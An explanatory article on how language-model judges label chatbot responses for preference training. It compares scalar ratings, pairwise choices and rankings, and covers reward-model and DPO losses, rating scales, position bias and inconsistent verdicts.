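# Ranking, pairwise choice and scalar rating as ways for an AI judge to label responses

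## What an AI judge is asked, and what its labels train

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it to answer questions by imitating example conversations. After that, they usually tune it on preferences, which are judgments about which of several answers to the same prompt is best. Developers use preferences because both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one.

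Human labelers supplied these judgments at first. AI judges, which are language models prompted to assess other models' responses, now do much of the work, mainly because they are cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and that of a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most such projects share. A pool of language models writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores or ranks them, and a fixed rule then picks one response as "chosen" and another as "rejected". A prompt with two responses marked this way is a preference pair, and a training set may hold hundreds of thousands of them.

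A model trained on an AI judge's labels can pick up the judge's preferences, even on subjects the training data hardly mention. The open model Tülu 3 learned from responses that GPT-4o had rated, and its training data hardly mention brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that preference training moved Tülu's choices of brand about 8 percentage points toward GPT-4o's. The interval around that figure is wide (2 to 14 points), and the test used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labeled the data.

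### One prompt, three kinds of label

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the refrigerator?" and four models answer:

- A: "Cold makes the starch recrystallize faster, which firms the crumb. Freezing nearly stops this, so freeze what you won't eat soon."
- B: "Starch recrystallizes faster at refrigerator temperatures."
- C: "The dry air in the refrigerator draws the water out."
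- D: "It doesn't. Cold keeps bread fresh."

A judge could label them in any of these ways:

| Scheme | What the judge sees | What it might return |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar rating, 1 to 5 | One response per call, four calls | A: 4, B: 4, C: 2, D: 1 |
| Pairwise choice | Two responses per call, six calls to cover every pair | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D |
| K-wise ranking, K = 4 | All four responses in one call | A, B, C, D, from best to worst |

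A scalar rating is a number given to one response on a fixed scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and writes out its reasoning before the score. In a pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two responses, and can sometimes declare a tie. Lambert reproduces a well-known pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge reads a question and two answers, briefly explains its comparison, and ends with a letter that stands for the first answer, the second, or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to disregard the order and length of the answers, because judges tend to be swayed by both.

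The labels in the table give different information. A and B have the same rating, but the choice and the ranking separate them. Only the ratings show that the drop from B to C is larger than the drop from C to D. Ratings also give some indication of absolute quality. If all four answers had been wrong, a judge could have rated them all low, but a ranking would still have put one of them on top.

Authors use "ranking" to mean different things, which causes some confusion. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) calls a choice between two responses a "ranking", as do many other papers. A K-wise ranking, as in the table, orders K responses to one prompt from best to worst.

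### What the judge sees and what it returns

The table pairs each kind of label with the way the responses are usually shown, but other pairings are possible. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI judges, represents a judgment as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, $C_1$ to $C_n$ are the candidates it sees and $R$ is the result. The number of candidates $n$ can be one, two or more. Separately, $R$ can be a score for each candidate, an ordering of them, or a selection of the best.

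A judge can look at four responses together and still return a number for each. GPT-4 did this for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024). The dataset also contains overall scores, which GPT-4 gave to each response on its own. The two kinds of score look alike in a data file, but GPT-4 saw the competing responses only when giving the first kind.

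It can matter a good deal. *You're Hired* (2026) describes a system in which one language model interviews others and scores them, so that the best can work together. When the interviewer scored ten candidates one at a time, every one of them received 9 or 9.5 out of 10, though their answers visibly differed in quality. The developers then showed it the candidates' transcripts side by side, without names, and told it to give identical scores only where the answers were truly indistinguishable. The output remained a number, but the task had become a comparison. (The new instruction changed along with the new view, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A judge under orders to find differences will find some, real or not.)

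A judge that sees two responses can also rate each one separately, or grade how strongly it prefers one to the other. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses preference scales with two, three and five levels. The five-level scale runs from "much better" for one response, through a tie, to "much better" for the other, and the levels are converted to the numbers 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. These numbers compare the two responses and don't rate either one on its own.

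If a study finds that comparisons beat ratings, the cause may be that the judge saw the responses together, or it may be the form of the judge's answer. If the study changed both at once, its results can't be used to separate the two causes.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Preference pairs have two main uses. The older is to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer with a small one that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The trained reward model can score new responses without further labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its responses earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from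 human feedback (RLHF), even when the feedback comes from an AI judge.

A preference pair records only which response won. It holds no score for the reward model to copy. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, fills the gap by assuming that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

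$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score of response $y$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the sigmoid form. If two responses have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

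Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so pairwise choices can't show whether the responses to a prompt are good or bad in absolute terms. The model also gives each response a single score, which implies a consistent order, so it can't reproduce the verdicts of a judge that reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

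$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, $D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them. If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If it puts the chosen response ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13; if it puts the chosen response behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Pairs in the wrong order therefore push hardest on the parameters, and pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly push at all.

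### Direct Preference Optimization

Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the language model directly on preference pairs. This method, DPO, is now a common choice for AI-labeled data.

They began with the goal that RLHF already pursues, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model (normally a copy of the language model from before this stage):

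$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression $\pi$ is the language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

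The best model $\pi^*$ gives each response the reference model's probability, scaled up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical.

The trick is to turn the solution around and express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\rho^*(x,y)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ gives the response, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it.

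The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ term is the same for each and cancels. Put $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, in place of $\pi^*$, and call the new ratio $\rho_\theta$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

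This is the reward model loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, both relative to the reference. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives the chosen response a 73% chance of winning. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and does so by more when the implied rewards are in the wrong order.

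As with the reward model, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses tend to fall during DPO, with the rejected one falling further. This still reduces the loss, though it is not clear that anyone intended both probabilities to fall.

### Why other labels become pairs

Both losses take a prompt, a winning response and a losing response, so neither can directly use a rating of 4 or a third-place finish. Developers who have ratings or rankings therefore usually convert them into pairs, a step known as binarization.

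Converting ratings to pairs loses information. In the bread example, the ranking implies six pairs, but the ratings imply only five because A and B tied. Ties are generally dropped. Bansal and colleagues removed them before training because a model cannot learn from them with this kind of loss. The loss also treats A over D (rated 4 and 1) the same as C over D (2 and 1), although the gap between the ratings is three times as large. Finally, conversion assumes that the judge would have picked the higher-rated response in a direct comparison. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, cautions that a judge that rates one response 5 and another 4 would not necessarily pick the first.

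Training usually uses pairs, but ratings and rankings can be used without converting them. Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model directly on ratings, by rescaling them to between 0 and 1 and penalizing the squared error of the model's predictions. For rankings, Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses.

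### What would make one scheme better

One scheme might carry more information per label than another. It might also be less noisy, meaning the judge more often returns the same label when asked again or when the responses appear in a different order. The number of calls to the judge matters too, and it grows at a different rate for each scheme. With ten responses to a prompt, rating each alone takes 10 calls and comparing every pair takes 45, while a single call can rank them all but needs a much longer prompt.

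These advantages trade off against each other, and developers want them only as a means to a better model after training, which more accurate labels do not guarantee. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a recent open model, illustrates this. For some of the model's DPO data, the developers used no judge and took a response from a large model as chosen and one from a much smaller model as rejected. For other pairs, they used a GPT judge but deliberately made the rejected responses worse.

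## Scoring each response with a number

A developer who wants scalar ratings has several choices to make. The scale can have two levels or a hundred. The judge can give one overall score or separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. The prompt can include a rubric that defines each number or leave the numbers undefined. The judge can give an explanation before the score or just the number, and it can score a response with or without seeing competing ones.

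Many others copied the way Cui and colleagues settled these questions for UltraFeedback. Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on this kind of data.

### How GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback

The procedure had four steps:

1. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets.
2. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and had each write a response. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow (for example, to admit uncertainty), so that the responses would differ more.
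3. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each prompt dealt with one aspect, contained all four responses, and described what each number meant. For instruction-following, 1 meant no alignment with the instruction, 3 partial compliance, and 5 that the response met every requirement. GPT-4 also wrote a rationale for each rating.
4. In a separate call for each response, GPT-4 played the part of a teacher. It wrote a critique and then gave an overall score from 1 to 10, with no guidance on the numbers except that 1 was worst and 10 was best.

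The aspect ratings combine rating with comparison, because Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 the four responses together to keep its standards from drifting between calls.

UltraFeedback averages each response's four aspect ratings into a single score. Each rating is a whole number from 1 to 5, so the average can take 17 values, making it a finer scale than any single aspect. The four responses to each prompt form six pairs, for a total of 383,802 across the dataset, but the paper reports 340,025. The missing 11% are presumably pairs with equal averages, though the paper includes no explanation.

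They also trained a reward model on each kind of score, mixed with the same datasets of human preferences, and tested how often it agreed with people. The aspect ratings did slightly better, at 71.0% on average against 69.9% for the overall scores, and most of the difference came from one of the four test sets. Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons: specific questions may get more precise answers than a general one, and seeing the responses together may have kept GPT-4 consistent. The experiment can't separate these, because both changed at once, along with the length of the scale. (The released overall scores also had a fault, which may account for some of the gap.)

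### What a rating offers

A rating applies to a single response, so a developer can reuse it when adding more responses. If four responses already have ratings, rating a fifth takes one more call to the judge, while comparing it with each of the others takes four. Reuse works properly only when the judge scores each response alone, because a response that GPT-4 rated 4 alongside three others might have received a 3 or a 5 alongside different ones.

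Ratings also allow comparisons across prompts. If response A beat B on one prompt and C beat D on another, those two verdicts don't show whether A is better than C. With ratings, a developer can drop the prompts on which every response was poor, or keep only the best responses in the whole collection. To select training data, *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) kept the top-scoring response to each prompt, then the highest-scoring 10%, 25% or 50% of those.

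Developers can also use the size of the gap between two ratings. Cui and colleagues trained their reward model to put a wider margin between two responses when their ratings were further apart.

All this assumes that a score means roughly the same thing each time, which is only partly true. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared several models' scores for student essays with human scores. On essays from Brazil's national school exam, which graders mark out of 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. A judge's severity cancels out when it rates both responses in a pair, but comparing one response's score from the most lenient model with the other's from the harshest would be close to meaningless.

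Judges also compress the scale. In the same study, they scored the weakest fifth of the essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the judges' scores differed by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each one-point difference in the human label. Noise in the human labels explains part of this, since comparing one human rater with another in the same way gave about 0.50. Even so, the difference between two of a judge's ratings probably understates the difference in quality.

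### Bunching and ties

Judges normally give whole numbers, so when their scores fall in a narrow range, responses that differ slightly in quality get the same score. If judges could give any number, a narrower range wouldn't change the order of the responses.

In an UltraFeedback example printed by Cui and colleagues, four models answered a question about the best time to take vitamin D supplements, and GPT-4 rated the responses 3, 4, 5 and 5 for instruction-following. The two responses rated 5 are quite different. One is a chatty numbered list of guidelines, and the other mentions research in favor of a large dose every week or few weeks. Yet GPT-4 gave nearly the same rationale for both ratings. The instruction-following ratings rank the responses in five of the six possible pairs, but the two best responses tie.

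When two responses get the same rating, the judge's scores don't show which one to mark as chosen, and picking at random would be wrong half the time. Developers usually discard the pair, even though they have already paid for both ratings. Discarding ties also skews the data, because most ties are between responses of similar quality, so a larger share of the remaining pairs have one response that is clearly better.

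Ties are common because judges tend to use only the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs with a known preferred response. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, gave both responses the same score in 42.5%, and rated the rejected response higher in only 7.4%.

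### Longer scales

The obvious remedy is a longer scale, which Gondara and colleagues tested on 15,406 responses from UltraFeedback. Three judges scored each response on three scales, which were accept or reject, 1 to 5, and 0 to 100. Only the final instruction in the prompt changed between scales.

To measure how much of a scale a judge really uses, let $p_k$ be the share of responses that receive score $k$. The chance that two randomly drawn responses tie is the sum of the squares of these shares, and its inverse can serve as an effective number of levels:

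$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

A judge that used all ten levels of a ten-point scale equally often would have $D = 10$. If it instead gave half the responses an 8, 30% a 7 and 20% a 9, two responses would tie with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the scale would effectively have $D = 1/0.38 \approx 2.6$ levels.

| Scale | Chance that two random responses tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
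|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The ranges cover the three judges. Moving from 5 levels to 101 gave two to three times the resolution, because the judges used only 33 to 37 of the available numbers and put most of their scores on multiples of five. This still seems worth having, as it costs almost nothing. It may not matter much for the final model, however. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the responses that each format selected and found no reliable difference between formats, though the experiment could have missed a modest one. (The models learned by imitating the selected responses, so the result may not carry over to preference pairs.)

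The range of the scale can also matter, apart from the number of levels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students rate the same 150 items on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. They measured agreement between the two groups' average scores with a statistic that equals 1 only when the scores match exactly. Agreement was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, the test closest to ordinary chat, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale. With so few items, these results don't establish that any one scale is best.

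Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on thirteen scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on a 0–5 scale. The effect was larger for tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, than for tasks with checkable answers. It was largest for unusual ranges. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, over 80% of the scores differed by more than 10 points. A shift that affected every response to a prompt equally would leave the preference pairs unchanged, so not all of these differences would affect the training data. The results are still a good reason to use a conventional range and not to mix scores from different scales.

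### Reading a finer score from the judge's probabilities

There is a way to get a finer score without changing the scale. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the judge is about to write its score, it has a probability for "1", another for "2", and so on. Developers usually take the most probable score, which is the mode of this distribution. They could instead take the mean, weighting each score by its probability:

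$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, p(k)$$

where $K$ is the top of the scale and $p(k)$ is the probability of score $k$.

Consider again the question about bread in the refrigerator, on which answers A and B both received a 4. The judge's probabilities might have been as follows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
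| Answer B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

The two answers tie when scored by the mode, so the pair yields no preference. The mode ignores the judge's lean toward 5 for A and toward 3 for B. The mean includes it, so A wins by 0.65.

*Beyond Yes and No* (2023) had already used the same weighted average to score documents for search. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tests it more thoroughly on chat responses, with GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered ratings of single responses and judgments of pairs. When the judges rated single responses from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, switching to the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. When GPT-4o ranked whole lists, the mean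 and the mode were about equally accurate, but the mean gave better-calibrated probabilities, with a lower squared error on all three test sets.

Ties explain almost all of the mean's gain over the mode for single ratings. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and the scoring rule gave half a point for each tie. On those pairs, the mean picked the right response 72% of the time. This accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, of the total gain of 4.0.

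When the researchers extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often (20%) and were less accurate. The longer scale did help when they rounded the mean to a whole number, cutting ties from 16% to 3%.

Asking the judge to reason first can make the mean score less useful. After writing an explanation, the judges put most of their probability on one score, so the mean gave little more information than the mode. On RewardBench, the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution was less than half as wide with an explanation as without one. When ratings and paired scores were read as means, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Leaving it out raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. The experiments used only one prompt for brief explanations in each setting, so they are weak evidence about newer models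 that reason at length before they answer.

Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. Developers using them can instead ask for the score several times, with some randomness in the output, and average the results. This also breaks ties, but it multiplies the cost.

### How far fine scales close the gap with ranking

If ties are the main weakness of ratings, a finer scale should narrow the gap between ratings and direct comparison. The most direct test comes from search, where a language model sorts documents by their relevance to a query. Many researchers there had concluded that models are better at comparing documents than at scoring them one at a time. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie et al., 2025) points out that the earlier comparisons often limited scoring to two labels, relevant and not relevant.

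The study used the top 100 keyword-search results for each query in ten public datasets. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) scored each document on its own from 0 to 10, and also ranked the documents in batches. The results below are for GPT-4o on four of the datasets. The measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are in the top ten.

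| Dataset | 2 levels | 5 levels | 11 levels | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 2019 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.747 |
| Covid | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.852 |
| News | 0.429 | 0.479 | 0.487 | 0.531 |
| SciFact | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.799 |

Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of levels from two to five. With 11 levels, ranking was significantly better than rating in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, and it used about 3.4 times as many tokens. Godfrey and colleagues used the mode throughout, and using the mean instead might have narrowed the gap further.

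Their follow-up weakens the result somewhat. They built two private test sets from tax documents, with relevance labels collected after the models' training cutoffs. Ranking was significantly better in all but one of the tests on these sets, though its advantage was small for GPT-4o and Claude. This may be because the models had seen the public datasets in training. A model that has memorized which documents are relevant will do well with either method, which would hide a real difference between them.

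The finding may also not carry over to chat. A keyword search returns many off-topic documents, and a judge can give those a low score without seeing anything else. Responses from good chat models are usually all on topic and differ in smaller ways, so single ratings tend to tie. Evidence from chat supports this doubt, at least for a strong judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o agreed with unanimous human verdicts on MT-Bench 83.6% of the time when it rated responses singly on a nine-point scale and the researchers took the mean, and 86.8% of the time when it ranked the responses together.

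## Choosing between two responses

In a forced pairwise choice, the judge must pick a winner. Some prompts instead allow a tie, and others ask how strongly the judge prefers the winner, with answers such as "slightly better" or "much better".

A forced choice labels every pair, even when the responses are equally good and the label means little. A tie option avoids this, but judges differ in how readily they use it. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, pairs of judges agreed 66–76% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 82–91% of the time when neither judge had called a tie.

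### The case for comparing

A judge choosing between two responses only has to detect a difference between them, without applying a consistent standard for what a 7 means, as it must when rating them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) summarizes the usual view that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments.

The argument depends on the assumptions that a judge is better at ordering responses than at scoring them, that its verdict doesn't depend on which response comes first, and that it applies the same criteria to every pair, so that its verdicts are consistent with one another.

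In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) offers evidence that judges order responses better than they score them. GPT-4.1-nano scored 480 responses from 0 to 1, and GPT-5's scores served as the reference. The smaller model gave 61% of the responses a score of exactly 0.85, and its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (0.39). Yet when it scored two responses differently, GPT-5 agreed on which was better 74% of the time.

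However, GPT-4.1-nano never compared two responses in this test. The order came from its ratings, so the result supports converting ratings into pairs as much as it supports asking the judge to choose. A smaller set of 49 pairs, in which both responses answered the same prompt, gives better support for choosing. The ratings tied on 47% of those pairs, and asking the judge to choose might have separated some of them.

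### The order swap

Many judges favor whichever response is in a particular position. The usual check is the order swap:

1. The judge compares the responses with A first and B second.
2. In a separate call, it compares them with B first and A second.
3. The developer translates the verdicts back into responses. "The first is better" means A in the first call and B in the second.
4. If both verdicts name the same response, that response wins. If they disagree, the pair counts as a tie.

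*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule as the standard baseline, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also records a win only when both orders agree. When the labels are for training, developers usually drop tied pairs.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. On 70 of them its verdict depends on the content and is right 90% of the time. On the other 30 it picks the first response, which is right half the time if the order is random.

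| | Calls | Labels | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per pair, random order | 100 | 100 | 78 | 22 | 78% |
| Order swap, reversed verdicts dropped | 200 | 70 | 63 | 7 | 90% |

The swap doubles the number of calls and loses 30 labels, half of which were right, but it cuts the share of wrong labels from 22% to 10%. It can't catch the remaining seven errors because the judge makes them in both orders. For example, a judge biased toward long responses will choose them in either position.

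A developer can keep the 30 pairs by averaging the judge's token probabilities over the two orders, if those probabilities are available. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the verdicts reverse, but the average is 65%, so A wins. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Wang and colleagues found that combining probabilities in this way cut the share of small groups of responses with contradictory verdicts from 15.2% to 4.4%. Some of that improvement is nearly automatic, since most of the contradictions involved ties and the method produces fewer ties.

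Another option, which *DIAL* (2026) discusses, is to add the effect of order to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + \delta)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the two responses and $\delta$ is the advantage of coming first. The sign of $\delta$ can change from one task to another. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compare reading passages for school students and, separately, student essays. When its verdict changed with the order, it had favored the first text 97% of the time for the passages and 3% of the time for the essays. The position GPT-4o-mini favored also differed between studies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it favored the second summary in 273 of 329 cases where position had affected the verdict, while in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it mostly favored the first response, on 21 of 29 questions.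 A correction estimated on one kind of text could therefore make the labels worse on another.

### How consistent current judges are

The order of the responses affects the newest judges much less than it affected those of 2024. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 439 pairs from DPO datasets. They sent each pair twice in the same order and once with the responses swapped, to separate the effect of order from randomness. Repeating the prompt changed 2 to 9 verdicts in 100. Swapping the responses changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt did, compared with 37 more for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for the older GPT-4o.

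Order still affects cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight were sensitive to order, and in the worst case, swapping the responses changed 24 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the comparison did. Two of the eight are based on Qwen3.8-27B, which was one of the five judges that order hardly affected.

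The similarity of the responses also matters. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts disagreed, including changes between a win and a tie.

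| Judge | Six different models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Different students judged the two orders, so their figures include disagreement between people. The hard version is closer to preference training in which the model being trained writes all the responses. A judge that looks consistent on a benchmark that mixes responses from different models may be much less consistent in that kind of training.

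Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is not a substitute for swapping the order of the responses, because a judge can give consistent answers and still favor one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with any built-in reasoning turned off. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the same position 69% of the time on a test where an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency after a swap, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers.

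These reversals matter more when the two responses are far apart, because then they are real errors. Brocai and Becker point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, two nearly equal responses should each win about half the time, so a reversed verdict on them mostly shows that they are close. On the school passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of pairs in the quarter that were furthest apart and 66% in the closest quarter. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, how well the judge reproduced the human ranking correlated strongly with its consistency on the far pairs (0.90) but only weakly with its consistency on the close pairs (0.25).

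So the order swap mostly discards close pairs, which leaves the training data with a larger share of pairs that have an obvious winner. Discarding ties between ratings has the same effect.

### Cycles

The remaining assumption is that the judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. They aren't if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern called intransitivity. Hidden scores can't reproduce such a cycle because they would need $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$, and the first two inequalities rule out the third.

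The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because it fixes how large the third preference must be. Each gap in score equals the logarithm of the odds of winning, and the gaps add up:

$$\ln\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the chance that A beats B. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. The odds of A beating C must then be 16 to 1, or 94%. A judge that preferred A to C only 60% of the time would break the model without ever producing a cycle.

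A cycle trains a reward model to score the three responses equally. With equal scores, each pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If the model instead puts A one point above B and B one point above C, it gets two verdicts right, with a loss of 0.31 each, but gets the third, C over A, wrong by two points, with a loss of 2.13. The average rises to 0.92. Equal scores minimize the loss because the gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, and a wrong gap raises the loss more than a right gap of the same size lowers it. In practice, the model also learns from other prompts, so the scores won't be exactly equal, but the cycle still pulls them together. The same holds for DPO, which applies the same loss to its implied rewards.

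If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the cycle is fairly harmless when the dataset contains all three comparisons, but worse when it contains only some of them. A model trained only on A over B and B over C will tend to put A above C, even though the judge preferred C. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain a cycle, so the contradiction goes unnoticed and the label depends on which pair the developer happened to pick.

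### How often judges contradict themselves

The most detailed study of non-transitivity is *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, ICML 2025). It used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, with responses from 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

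They then looked for contradictions among the verdicts on three models' responses to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in ability and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted itself on 21–23% in both cases. These figures include contradictions that involve ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. When any average above 50% counted as a win, the rates fell below 3% for both judges.

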